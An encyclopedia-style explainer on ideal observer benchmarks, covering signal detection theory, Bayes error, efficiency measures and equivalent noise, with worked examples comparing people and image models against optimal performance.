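# Ideal observer benchmarks: measuring humans and AI against the best possible performance

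## What is an ideal observer?

An ideal observer is a hypothetical decision-maker that chooses the best possible response in a defined task from the evidence given. Its average score is the highest that any person or machine could achieve with the same evidence. Vision and hearing researchers have calculated this limit since the 1940s to find out how much of the information in a stimulus people use. The same calculation applies to a computer program that takes the same test. The term has a different meaning in moral philosophy, where it refers to an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial.

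A raw score needs to be compared with the best possible score because it depends on both the difficulty of the task and the skill of whoever takes it. A score of 70% is poor if the evidence would support 99%, but nearly perfect if it would support only 72%. In *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, Gold, Abbey, Tjan and colleagues (2009) explain that when someone does better on one task than on another, the scores alone cannot show whether the person used the information better or had more of it.

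### The ingredients

Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, build an ideal observer out of a generative model, a task and a decision rule.

The generative model consists of a prior and a likelihood for each state of the world. The prior is the probability of the state before any evidence is observed, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that state is the true one. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses both, because the generative model describes how the stimuli are produced. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate them, and checking a prior against real data can be a serious problem in itself.

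The task specifies what the observer has to do with the evidence (say whether a signal is there, name a letter, estimate a distance) and the penalty for each kind of mistake. For every possible piece of evidence, the decision rule selects the action with the lowest expected penalty. When all mistakes carry the same penalty, that means picking the most probable state. When the penalty grows with the square of the error, as it might for estimating a distance, the best answer is the average of the possible distances weighted by their probabilities, which may not be the most probable distance. An ideal observer for an image or a sound is therefore defined only once a task and a set of penalties are given. The definition includes no penalty for thinking time, however much computation the optimal rule requires.

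### The light switch

Kersten and Mamassian's simplest example is a lamp with a switch that someone out of sight sets to high or low. The observer gets one measurement of the light and must say which setting it was. The lamp is brighter on average at the high setting, but the measurements vary enough from trial to trial that a low setting sometimes gives a brighter reading than a high one. Suppose the readings average 10 units at low and 14 at high, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise that has a standard deviation of 2 at both settings.

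Suppose the meter shows 11. That is half a standard deviation above the low average and one and a half below the high average, and the Gaussian formula makes such a reading about 2.7 times as probable under low as under high. These are the likelihoods. What the observer needs is the posterior, the probability of each state once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(high | x) = p(x | high) · p(high) / p(x)

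Here x is the reading, and p(x) is a scaling term that makes the two posteriors add up to one. Suppose the reading is 11. If the two settings are equally common, the posterior for high is 27%, and the ideal observer answers "low". If the switch is at high on 80% of trials, the posterior for high is about 60%, and it answers "high".

A brighter reading always favours high, so the observer can decide using a single cutoff, called the criterion. It answers "high" when the reading is above the criterion and "low" when it is below. With equal priors the criterion is 12, where the two bell curves cross. When the setting is high on 80% of trials, the criterion drops to 10.6. Each criterion gives a hit rate, which is the share of high trials on which the observer answers "high", and a false alarm rate, which is the share of low trials on which it answers "high".

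| Share of trials at high | Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "high" above 12 (ideal) | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | "high" above 10.6 (ideal) | 95% | 38% | 11% |
| 80% | "high" above 12 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | always "high" | 100% | 100% | 20% |

An observer who keeps the criterion at 12 when the high setting is more common makes over 40% more errors than the ideal observer, even though nothing is wrong with their eyesight. Signal detection theory, the source of most of these ideas, measures sensitivity separately from the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of the noise's standard deviation, here (14 − 10)/2 = 2. An experimenter who sees only a person's answers can calculate d′ by converting the hit rate and the false alarm rate to z-scores (positions on a standard bell curve)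 and subtracting the second from the first. A hit rate of 84% with a false alarm rate of 16% gives a d′ of about 2, as does a hit rate of 95% with a false alarm rate of 38%.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best criterion for any mix of priors and costs. Counted in standard deviations from the low average, it is

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) · [ln(p(low)/p(high)) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

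where a miss is a high trial that the observer calls "low", and each cost is what the observer loses by being wrong instead of right. The two logarithms add, so costs move the criterion in the same way as priors. If both settings are equally common but a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the criterion again goes to 10.6. For airport baggage screeners the two terms pull in opposite directions: bombs are very rare, which argues for a high criterion, and missing one is a disaster, which argues for a low one. Landy cites evidence that people are bad at choosing a criterion when one state is much rarer than the other.

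### Why it still makes errors

The ideal observer of the lamp is wrong on 16% of trials when the settings are equally common, because the same reading can come from either setting. At a reading of 11, for example, the switch is at high 27% of the time, and those trials have the same reading as the others. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) gives the general definition used in machine learning, where the Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a given distribution of inputs and labels. With two classes, it is the smaller of the two posterior probabilities, averaged over the distribution of inputs. The Bayes error is a property of the data, so a better model cannot reduce it.

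For two equally common classes with Gaussian noise of the same size, the Bayes error depends only on d′. It equals the area under the standard bell curve beyond d′/2. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, express it using a signal-to-noise ratio whose square root is d′/2. The error is 50% when d′ is 0, because the two classes are then identical, and it falls to 31% when d′ is 1, 16% when it is 2, and about 2% when it is 4.

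An ideal observer can also make errors because an image is ambiguous, even when it contains no random noise. Kersten and Mamassian give the example of an observer judging the height and slant of an elliptical disk from its flat image. Slanting a disk away from the viewer shortens its image, so an image half a unit high could come from a disk half a unit high that faces the viewer, one four units high slanted at 83 degrees, or any of infinitely many in between. All of these disks are equally likely to produce the image, so the observer can choose between them only by using a prior, meaning knowledge of which disks and slants are common, and this will sometimes lead to the wrong answer.

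Turgeman and Tirer prove that an ideal observer making a two-way choice never does better by first processing the evidence, such as by removing noise from an image or running a recording through a neural network. The best classifier that works from the processed evidence errs at least as often as the best classifier that works from the original. This is because processing the evidence and then applying a rule is itself a rule for the original evidence, and the optimal rule does at least as well as any other. Processing also cannot increase the information that a signal carries about its cause, a related result that information theorists call the data processing inequality.

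Engineers nevertheless clean up their data all the time, and it works. According to Turgeman and Tirer, this is because a real classifier has to learn the generative model from a limited number of examples, whereas the ideal observer starts with it. They study a classifier that estimates the average of each class from training data and assigns each new item to the nearer average. For two classes with a d′ of 2, as far apart as the lamp's two settings, with 1,000 measurements per item and 100 training examples per class, their formula gives an error rate of about 34%, compared with 16% for the ideal observer. Compressing each item to 100 numbers while keeping the difference between the classes intact leaves the ideal observer's rate unchanged but lowers the classifier's to about 21%, because the classifier then has far fewer averages to estimate, each with a small error.

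New evidence, however, can raise the ceiling. Averaging a second independent reading of the lamp with the first raises d′ from 2 to 2.8 and halves the ideal observer's errors to 8%. The ideal observer's performance is therefore a valid ceiling only for performers who had the same evidence.

### Where the idea came from

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the faintest flash that people could see after adapting to the dark. Reichardt's *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye* gives the result as 54 to 148 photons arriving at the eye, of which at most 5 to 14 triggered rods, the light-sensitive cells of night vision. The flash fell on about 500 rods, so hardly any rod can have caught two photons, and a single photon must be enough to trigger a rod.

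The experiment also changed how people thought about inconsistent answers. Photons arrive at random, so a flash that delivers seven absorbed photons on average will deliver four or fewer about 17% of the time. An observer who sees the "same" flash on one trial and misses it on the next may be reporting accurately on two different flashes. Hecht and colleagues took this randomness to be the main source of the variation, according to *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* (Pugh, 2018). At about the same time, Albert Rose and Hessel de Vries, whom *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations* (Geisler, 1989) credits with the first ideal observers in vision, worked out that the best possible threshold for detecting a spot of light on a steady background rises with the square root of the background's intensity. The random fluctuation in the background grows at that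 rate, and the spot has to get brighter in proportion to stay equally detectable.

According to *Statistical Decision Theory*, the vocabulary of hits and false alarms came out of wartime problems such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine, and groups at MIT and the University of Michigan applied the mathematics to human behaviour at about the same time in the 1950s. At Michigan, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group wrote the papers on ideal signal detectors, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied them to psychophysics, according to Acoustics Today (2021). In 1958 Tanner and Birdsall defined efficiency as the share of the available evidence that an ideal observer would need to match the tested observer's performance. David Green and John Swets set out the theory in a 1966 book that became its standard text.

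Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, applied this way of thinking to the threshold of vision. In Pugh's account, Barlow argued from 1956 onwards that seeing a faint flash means distinguishing a signal from noise, and that some of the noise comes from within the retina, where light-catching molecules occasionally activate in complete darkness. On this view, Hecht's observers set a high criterion, saying "yes" only when they were sure. Later experimenters who asked for graded confidence ratings found that people could reliably detect flashes with a third of the energy or less. The Royal Society's *Dr Horace Barlow FRS* also credits Barlow with measuring the quantum efficiency of seeing, the fraction of arriving photons that vision uses. By the late 1970s, Barlow was applying ideal observers to higher-level tasks such as detecting symmetry in patterns.

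*Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people can detect a single photon, and its results show why it is useful to compute the best possible score. The experiment used a light source that emits photons in pairs, so that detecting one photon confirmed that its twin had gone to the observer's eye. Three trained volunteers had to say which of two moments contained the photon. Over 2,420 single-photon trials they were right 51.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The team estimated that only about 6% of those photons triggered any signal in the retina, so an ideal observer who caught every such signal and guessed on the rest would have scored just 53%. The evidence is weak, because the overall result alone narrowly misses the usual significance threshold, though the volunteers were right on 60% of the trials on which they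 felt confident. They did not exceed what an ideal detector could do with realistic losses and noise.

### A benchmark or a theory of perception

Researchers use ideal observers in two ways that are easily confused. As a benchmark, the ideal observer performs the same laboratory task as a person, under a generative model that the experimenter controls, and researchers measure how far the person falls short. As a theory of human perception, it is the proposal that the brain weighs prior knowledge against evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Experiments can test the theory's predictions, for example that someone with two cues to the slant of a surface will rely more on the more reliable one. Kersten and Mamassian point out that the theoretical use usually involves a simplified generative model, because the true optimum is too hard to calculate. The model may assume Gaussian noise when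 the real noise is different, or it may start from ready-made shapes when a person starts from patterns of light. The performance of an observer that is optimal for the simplified problem is therefore not a strict upper limit on performance in the real one.

Geisler thinks this confusion held the method back. Vision scientists neglected ideal observers partly because these models predicted human performance badly. The square-root law, for example, holds for people only over a limited range of brightness. Geisler replies that the ideal observer models the physical limits on performance, so poor agreement with human data does not refute it; only a mistake in the physics or the calculation could. When a person falls well short of it, the gap is useful because it shows that information was lost somewhere after the point where the calculation stops.

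A score reliably above the supposed ceiling is also informative. Gold and colleagues describe observers that are optimal but see only part of the stimulus, such as the flat outline of a solid object. If people outperform one of these observers, they must be using information it lacks. The same inference applies to a full ideal observer whose generative model contains a mistake. Such mistakes are hard to rule out outside the laboratory. Geisler warns that for most real-world tasks, measuring the information in a stimulus is enormously more complicated and may be impossible, because it requires knowing every stimulus that might occur and how often each does.

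## How is efficiency relative to the optimum measured?

Efficiency is the share of the evidence that an ideal observer would need to perform as well as the person or AI being tested. To measure it, researchers first calculate the ideal observer's performance on the same task. This calculation is simplest when the task is to find a known pattern in random noise.

### Matching an image to a template

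In an example task, an observer sees two grainy images and has to say which one contains a faint square. The grain is Gaussian noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel independently with a standard deviation of σ. The square covers 10 by 10 pixels and brightens each by 0.3σ. The observer knows in advance what the square looks like and where it will appear.

Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, derive the best strategy for tasks of this kind. They start from the probability of an image R given a template T, which is a noise-free picture of one possible pattern. The pixels vary independently, so the probability of the whole image is the product of the probabilities of its pixels. Multiplying Gaussians adds their exponents, which gives

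p(R | T) = constant × exp(−‖R − T‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖R − T‖² is the squared difference between image and template at each pixel, summed over all the pixels. If every template is equally common, Bayes' rule gives the highest posterior to the template with the smallest sum. The ideal observer compares the image with each stored template and picks the closest.

Expanding the square makes the rule simpler still:

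‖R − T‖² = ‖R‖² − 2 R·T + ‖T‖²

The first term is the same for every template, so it doesn't affect the choice. The last is the template's energy, which also drops out if all the templates have equal energy. That leaves R·T, the cross-correlation, which multiplies the image by the template pixel by pixel and sums the results. To tell two patterns A and B apart in one image, the observer needs only one template, the difference A − B, as in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*. The ideal observer's sensitivity is then d′ = ‖A − B‖/σ. When neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, the best rule is still a weighted sum of pixels, according to *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, but the weights also depend on how the noise is correlated.

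For the faint square, the ideal observer adds up the brightness of the 100 pixels in each image and picks the image with the larger total. The square raises the total by 100 × 0.3σ = 30σ. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 10σ, because independent errors partly cancel. The ideal observer therefore has a d′ of 3, compared with 0.3 for a single pixel.

A choice between two images involves two noisy totals, so the noise in their difference is √2 times as large. The share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. A d′ of 3 gives 98.3%. ASA Standards' *detectability index*, an entry in the terminology of the Acoustical Society of America, has the same formula in reverse, for calculating d′ from a score:

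d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(proportion correct)

When the observer sees one image and must say whether it contains the square, the factor is 2 instead of √2, provided the observer is not biased towards either answer. The same ideal observer, with a d′ of 3, would get 93.3% right in this task. Using the wrong factor for one of the two observers being compared would double or halve the calculated efficiency.

### Several views of one object

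A cone looks different from the side and from above, so recognising it means matching one label to several templates. Tjan and colleagues used four objects (a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid) with eight views of each. The probability that an image shows the cone is the sum of the probabilities that it shows each view of the cone. The ideal observer therefore picks the object i with the largest value of

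L(i) = Σⱼ exp(−‖R − Tᵢⱼ‖² / 2σ²) · P(Tᵢⱼ)

where Tᵢⱼ is view j of object i and P(Tᵢⱼ) is its prior probability. The closest single template does not always win. Suppose one view of the cone contributes 5 to its sum and the other seven contribute almost nothing, while three views of the wedge contribute 3 each. The best match is a cone, but the ideal observer answers "wedge", because 9 is more than 5.

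No simple formula gives this observer's accuracy, so Tjan and colleagues simulated it. Their program ran 600 trials at one contrast (the strength of the object against its background), raised or lowered the contrast depending on the score, and repeated this until the score came within 0.3 percentage points of 79%. Chance alone moves a score over 600 trials by about 1.7 points, so the threshold was less exact than that tolerance suggests.

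The same sum can account for uncertainty about position, with an extra set of templates for every place where the object might appear. When the team let small silhouettes appear in any of 1,000 positions, the ideal observer needed twice the signal energy to reach its threshold. People's thresholds did not change, so their efficiency doubled even though they saw no better. Their original efficiency was low partly because the ideal observer had used the object's exact position and they had not. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) gives this as a general reason why ideal observers outperform people: ideal observers know exactly how the stimuli are generated, whereas human vision is adapted to natural scenes.

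### Three formulas for efficiency

Efficiency can be a ratio of samples, a ratio of energies or a squared ratio of sensitivities.

The ratio of samples is the measure closest to the original meaning of "efficiency" in statistics, where Ronald Fisher introduced the term in 1925. It is the number of samples the ideal observer needs divided by the number the tested observer needs for the same performance. In the faint square, each pixel is a sample. An ideal observer restricted to n of the 100 pixels has a d′ of 0.3√n, so it reaches a d′ of 1 with about 11 pixels. Someone who sees all 100 pixels and reaches a d′ of 1 has an efficiency of about 0.11. Samples can also be examples to learn from, so researchers can apply the measure to language models that learn a task from their prompts.

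Psychophysicists more often use energy, which for a pattern of fixed size is proportional to the square of its contrast. ASA Standards' *efficiency (of a detector)* defines efficiency as the signal-to-noise energy ratio that an ideal detector requires, divided by the ratio that the detector under study requires for the same performance. The definition applies to people, animals and machines alike, so it covers an AI model. With the same noise for both, the formula is

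η = E_ideal / E

where η (eta) is efficiency and each E is a threshold energy. The ideal observer reaches a d′ of 1 when the square is brighter than its background by 0.1σ per pixel. Our observer needed 0.3σ, three times the contrast and so nine times the energy, which again gives 0.11. Because of the squaring, low efficiencies look more dramatic than the contrasts behind them. The 3–8% that Tjan and colleagues measured for people recognising objects means contrast thresholds three to six times the ideal observer's, and the figure of about 0.00007 that Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026), in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, report for 18 image classifiers means thresholds about 120 times as high.

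The last formula compares sensitivities on identical stimuli:

η = (d′ / d′_ideal)²

For the faint square, this is (1/3)², or 0.11. The three formulas agree here because the square of the ideal observer's d′ is proportional to both the number of pixels and the signal energy. That holds for any known pattern in Gaussian noise of fixed strength, at least on average over random selections of pixels. It does not hold for Tjan and colleagues' objects, because an observer who does not know which view to expect gains more from a rise in contrast when the contrast is low. A ratio of energies and a ratio of squared sensitivities can then differ, so a published efficiency needs to be labeled as one or the other.

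Even with a known pattern, efficiency may depend on how hard the test is. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, described their observers' performance with the curve d′ = (C/C′)ⁿ, where C is the contrast, C′ is the contrast at which d′ is 1, and n sets the steepness. For the ideal observer, n is 1. Suppose a person's n is 2, and their d′ is 1 at a contrast where the ideal observer's is 3. Doubling the contrast raises the person's d′ to 4 and the ideal observer's to 6, so efficiency rises from 0.11 to 0.44. No single efficiency describes this person, although the formulas still agree at each contrast. Small differences in difficulty should matter less. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* aimed for 80% correct and treated its efficiencies as representative of that level even when people scored somewhat above or below it.

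Kersten and Mamassian explain why experimenters often compare thresholds instead of scores on the same stimuli. If the task is hard enough for the ideal observer to make a modest number of mistakes, a person may be close to guessing, and measuring how far above chance they are would take a great many trials. Experimenters can instead find the threshold, the stimulus strength each observer needs to reach the same score.

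An observer can also take in the evidence and still have low efficiency. Some people may match probabilities, choosing each answer as often as it is likely to be true. When the lamp's meter shows 11, the ideal observer always answers "low" and is right 73% of the time. A probability matcher who has calculated the posterior perfectly answers "high" on 27% of such trials and is right only 61% of the time. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* calls the d′ calculated from such an observer's accuracy "apparent", because the standard conversion assumes that the observer compares the evidence with a fixed criterion.

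Some comparisons do not need the ideal observer's threshold at all. Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, wanted to know how much efficiency people lose when they have to combine the parts of something, such as the letters of a word. They designed tasks in which the ideal observer needs the same total energy however many parts there are, so its threshold cancels when one efficiency is divided by another. Their formula is

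η = η₁ · nᵏ⁻¹

where η₁ is the efficiency for a single part, n is now the number of parts, and k measures how well the observer combines them. With perfect combination k is 1 and nothing is lost. Detecting each part separately, and succeeding if any one of them is visible, gives a k of about 0.57 in vision. With four parts, such an observer keeps about 55% of their efficiency for one.

### Equivalent noise and sampling efficiency

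Three imperfect observers of the faint square can all have a d′ of 1.5 and an efficiency of 0.25 for different reasons. The first adds up only the central 5 by 5 pixels, so it misses three quarters of the signal. The second adds up a 20 by 20 pixel region around the square, which includes the whole signal but makes the standard deviation of the noise twice what it needs to be. The third adds up exactly the right pixels, but its own visual system adds random noise with three times the variance of the noise in the image.

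Changing the noise in the image distinguishes the third observer from the other two. When the image noise is very strong, the third observer's fixed internal noise hardly matters, and its efficiency approaches 1. The other two stay at an efficiency of 0.25 because they add up the wrong pixels at every noise level.

Researchers therefore measure thresholds at several noise levels and plot threshold energy against the strength of the noise. Legge and colleagues describe the result as a straight line:

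E = k(N + N_eq)

N is the noise spectral density, a measure of noise strength in the same units as signal energy, and k is the slope of the line. N_eq is the equivalent noise, the amount of image noise that would explain the observer's threshold for a noiseless image. If the threshold is the energy that gives a d′ of 1, an ideal observer has a slope of 1 and no equivalent noise. Any other observer's sampling efficiency is 1/k, so a line twice as steep as the ideal observer's means a sampling efficiency of 0.5.

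Two noise levels are enough to fix a straight line. Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, recommend measuring one threshold without noise, E₀, and another, E, in strong noise. Then

N_eq = N · E₀/(E − E₀)

sampling efficiency = E_ideal/(E − E₀)

Legge and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical observers. Two of them, B and C, have the same threshold on a plain background for different reasons.

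| Observer | Threshold without noise | Threshold at N = 4 | Equivalent noise | Sampling efficiency | Total efficiency at N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

An ordinary sensitivity test would give B and C the same score. In noise, C needs much more energy than B, because C uses the evidence less well. Total efficiency, in the last column, is the ratio E_ideal/E. It includes the effect of internal noise and approaches sampling efficiency as the image noise gets stronger. By Pelli and Farell's rule of thumb, the noise should at least double the threshold, and once the threshold has quadrupled, measurement error hides the remaining difference between the two efficiencies.

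The term "sampling efficiency" suggests that the observer skipped some of the samples, which is true of the observer who used the central 25 pixels but not of the one who used 400. Pelli and Farell prefer the neutral name "high-noise efficiency". Saying that someone with an efficiency of 0.25 "uses" a quarter of the evidence is shorthand for saying that they do as well as an ideal observer would with a quarter of it.

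Pelli and Farell knew of no exceptions to the straight line for white noise, which is equally strong at all the spatial frequencies that matter to the observer. They also report that estimates of a person's equivalent noise were the same whether the task was to identify gratings, letters or words, as one would expect if the method measures a property of the observer's visual system rather than of the task.

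The interpretation of the line is less secure because it assumes that the observer works the same way at every noise level. Critics have argued that white noise makes some of the brain's visual channels suppress others, which would raise the threshold in noise for reasons unrelated to efficiency. *To characterize contrast detection, noise should be extended, not localized* replies that this suppression appears to be weak. *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* warns that nonlinear responses to contrast could be mistaken for internal noise. *Dissociable effects of element-lifetime and stimulus-duration on local and global motion processing* notes that people judging the average direction of moving dots may not average the dots at all when the noise is low. In each case the two thresholds are still sound measurements, but the split between internal noise and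 inefficiency might be wrong.

### A person, a model and the ideal observer

Suppose a person picks the right image on 76% of trials in the faint-square test, and a trained model scores 92% on the same images.

| Observer | Correct | d′ | Efficiency | Pixels an ideal observer would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 76% | 1 | 0.11 | 11 |
| Model | 92% | 2 | 0.44 | 44 |
| Ideal | 98.3% | 3 | 1 | 100 |

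Headroom is the gap between an observer's performance and the ideal observer's on the same evidence. Measured by accuracy, the person has 22.3 percentage points of headroom, all of it superhuman headroom, meaning room for a machine to do better than people. The model has closed 16 of those points, or about 72%, and has 6.3 left.

The model's efficiency is 0.44, meaning that an ideal observer could match it using 44 of the 100 pixels. The person's efficiency is 0.11, so the model has closed about 38% of the gap between the person and the ideal observer, whose efficiency is 1. The model still makes more than four times as many errors as the ideal observer. Accuracy makes the model look closer to ideal because each further percentage point near the top of the scale takes a larger increase in d′.

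The share of the accuracy gap that a model closes also depends on the difficulty of the test. Keep the efficiencies of both performers fixed and change only the brightness of the square:

| Brightness per pixel | Person | Model | Ideal | Share of accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15σ | 64% | 76% | 86% | 56% |
| 0.3σ | 76% | 92% | 98.3% | 72% |
| 0.6σ | 92% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 97% |

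The model looks almost perfect on the easiest version, although it uses the evidence no better there than on the hardest. Efficiency is therefore a better measure for comparing models across tests of different difficulty, as long as it is reasonably stable across difficulty.

Estimating efficiency precisely takes many trials. If the model's 92% comes from 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its efficiency runs from about 0.24 to 0.67. With 1,000 trials, it narrows to between 0.37 and 0.51. The estimate is less precise when scores are very high, because d′ then depends on only a handful of errors.

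### Beating a restricted ideal observer

A restricted ideal observer makes the best possible decisions under a stated limit, such as seeing only part of the image or following a fixed strategy. Someone who reliably beats it must have used evidence or a strategy that the restriction ruled out.

An ideal observer that sees only the central 5 by 5 pixels of the faint square has an efficiency of 0.25. The model, at 0.44, scores 178% relative to this observer, so it must be using pixels outside the centre. The person, at 0.11, scores 44%, which could mean that they use only the centre and use it poorly, or that they use the whole square even more poorly. Only a score above 100% shows that a subject uses information the restricted observer lacks.

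Restricted observers can also show how much a particular shortcut lowers efficiency. *Ideal Observers and Efficiency* describes building a suspected limitation into the ideal observer and checking how much people's efficiency rises when they are compared with the new version. Tjan and colleagues tried this with the rule for combining views. Their restricted observer picked the object with the single best-matching view instead of adding up all eight. Its efficiency was still 95%, so even if people take that shortcut, it explains almost none of their shortfall.

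Liu, Knill and Kersten (1995), in *Object classification for human and ideal observers*, used a restricted observer to test the theory that the brain stores an object as a set of flat snapshots and compares each new image with them one at a time. People studied a bent wire object from 11 viewpoints, then saw two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. In some conditions, their efficiency relative to an ideal observer limited to flat snapshots was above 100%, which means they did better than any system that uses snapshots in this way could. Relative to an ideal observer that uses all the information in the images, their efficiency was 20% at most.

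A score above 100% does not by itself show what people used that the restricted observer lacked. In a follow-up, *2D Observers for Human 3D Object Recognition?*, Liu and Kersten let the restricted observer also stretch, shear and rotate its snapshots to fit a new image. However, it received only the positions of the object's corners, while people could also see shading and which parts hid others, so people might have done better simply because they had more evidence. The researchers therefore compared familiar viewpoints with new ones, reasoning that the extra cues were about equally useful for both. If people merely adjusted snapshots, their efficiency relative to this observer should have been no higher for new viewpoints than for familiar ones. It was higher for irregular and symmetric objects, which suggests that people had worked out something about the object's three-dimensional shape.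 Flat V-shaped objects did not show this advantage, as expected, because stretching and shearing a snapshot captures everything that rotation does to a flat object. The study had only three participants, and the difference passed the usual 5% significance threshold in a comparison across six objects.

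## How close to optimal is human vision?

People can come fairly close to the ideal observer when they look for a simple pattern whose shape they already know. In 1981 Arthur Burgess, Horace Barlow and two colleagues reported in *Science* that people had an efficiency of 70% with simple striped patterns in noise. Correcting for the noise inside the observers raised the figure to 83%. Many results for such tasks are lower. *Human and Quasi-Bayesian Observers of Images Limited by Quantum Noise* (Myers, Wagner and colleagues, 1994) gives a range of 30–50% for detecting known signals in white noise or telling them apart.

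Efficiency is usually much lower when people have to recognise something. Tjan and colleagues wanted to know whether object recognition reaches 30–40%, and measured 3–8% for their wedge, cone, cylinder and pyramid. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, list results from other experiments of the 1990s:

| What people identified | Efficiency |
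|---|---|
| Letters, filtered to the best band of detail | 42% |
| Ordinary letters | 16% |
| Letters partly masked by filtered noise | 13% at best |
| Letters from various alphabets | 4–16% |
| Bent wire objects | 10–20% |
| Facial expressions | 9% |

### Letters and faces

The 42% comes from *Object Spatial Frequencies, Retinal Spatial Frequencies, Noise, and the Efficiency of Letter Discrimination* (Parish and Sperling, 1991). Parish and Sperling filtered the 26 capital letters into bands of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit into the height of a letter. Low frequencies carry the coarse shape and high frequencies the sharp edges. They put the noise through the same filters. Three people could look for as long as they liked before typing the letter they thought they saw.

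Efficiency peaked at 1.5 cycles per letter, where only the coarse shape is left, and fell to about 10% in the highest band, which averaged about 20 cycles per letter. People's raw performance was best in that highest band, where they could tolerate the most noise. But the ideal observer also did better at high frequencies, mainly because each band was two octaves wide (its upper limit was four times its lower one) and a high band of that width contains many more independent components than a low one. Moving people from 12 centimetres to almost four metres from the screen made no difference, so the size of the detail relative to the letter mattered, not its size on the retina.

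Gold, Bennett and Sekuler used ten letters and ten faces, all of people their observers knew well. When they kept only a one-octave band of each image, efficiency for letters stayed nearly constant from 2.2 to 35 cycles per letter, but faces became almost impossible to identify. One observer could identify them in only one of the seven bands, and another in two. The ideal observer could identify the faces in every band, so the filtered images still contained enough information for the task, but people couldn't use it. The human results alone would have suggested that a narrow band of a face doesn't contain enough information to tell one person from another.

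### Searching for a target

Uncertainty about where a target will appear makes any detection task harder, but it can raise human efficiency. In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, five people looked for a small blurred spot in four kinds of noise. In one task, a cross marked the only place the spot could appear, and they said whether it was there. In the other, the spot was always present somewhere in a square, and they clicked where they thought it was. A click within five pixels of the spot's centre counted as correct.

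In the second task, the ideal observer calculates the probability that the spot is centred on each of the region's 16,384 pixels. It then adds up the probabilities within five pixels of each possible click and clicks where the total is highest. People's efficiency was 35–59% at the marked place and 63–82% in the search, depending on the noise.

A likely explanation for the higher efficiency in the search is that people make poor use of an exact position, so they lose less than the ideal observer when it becomes uncertain. This would also explain the result with Tjan and colleagues' small silhouettes. Another possible explanation is that the marked-place task makes people keep a steady criterion for answering "yes", while the search doesn't. But efficiency was higher still, at 78–92%, in a third task where the spot was missing on half the trials, so that people had to search and also keep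 a criterion. The researchers also estimated how people weighted different spatial frequencies, and the weights were closer to ideal in the search.

*Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* (2025) measured how much worse people detect a target when they don't know where it will appear and can't move their eyes. Four people had an average d′ of 2.17 and an accuracy of 84% when a cue marked the target's location, but 1.22 and 70% when it could be at any of 19 locations. Most of that drop is unavoidable, because noise at any of the 19 locations can look like a target. By a rough calculation, an ideal searcher would be right only about 69% of the time, assuming a d′ of 2.17 at every location, independent noise and a target on half the trials. The comparison is approximate because people see better at the centre of gaze than around it, but it suggests that poor searching explains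 little of the drop.

People do much worse than the ideal observer when the evidence is both uncertain and spread out. In an example from Myers and colleagues, people detect a grid of bright points in noise quite well if they know where every point should be, perhaps by checking a few small areas in turn. Their efficiency drops sharply if each point shifts slightly at random. The same happens with large patterns of random dots, with mirror symmetry and with diffuse liver disease in medical images. Myers and colleagues suspect that people don't have enough memory or time to use as many numbers at once as the ideal calculation does.

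### Size, detection and internal noise

Tjan and colleagues traced the low efficiencies they measured mainly to the size of the objects, uncertainty about position, and poor detection. Internal noise, familiarity, the style of drawing, and the need to group different views under one name mattered less.

Size affects efficiency because an ideal observer adds up a signal over any area, whereas people can do so only up to a limit. People can be more efficient at recognising an object than at detecting it, even though someone who can hardly see that an object is there would presumably struggle to say what it is. In *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects*, Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) found this for blurred silhouettes, but not for blurred line drawings.

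The result is possible because each task has its own ideal observer. The ideal observer for detection uses the whole filled-in silhouette, while the one for recognition needs only the regions where two silhouettes differ, which lie near the edges. Human vision responds strongly to edges and weakly to uniform areas, so it misses much of the evidence for detection but less of it for recognition. A computer simulation by Braje and colleagues suggests that viewing the image through a single band of spatial frequencies is enough to produce this pattern.

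Internal noise may better explain why some people are less efficient than others. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* (2025) cites work by Chin and Burge on judging speed, in which differences in efficiency between people came almost entirely from differences in internal noise. The stereo-depth experiments also suggest that different people perform the same calculation on an image and then add different amounts of noise. The study takes this as a sign that evolution has tuned the calculation to natural images, but agreement between people is weak evidence of that, since everyone could share the same inefficient method.

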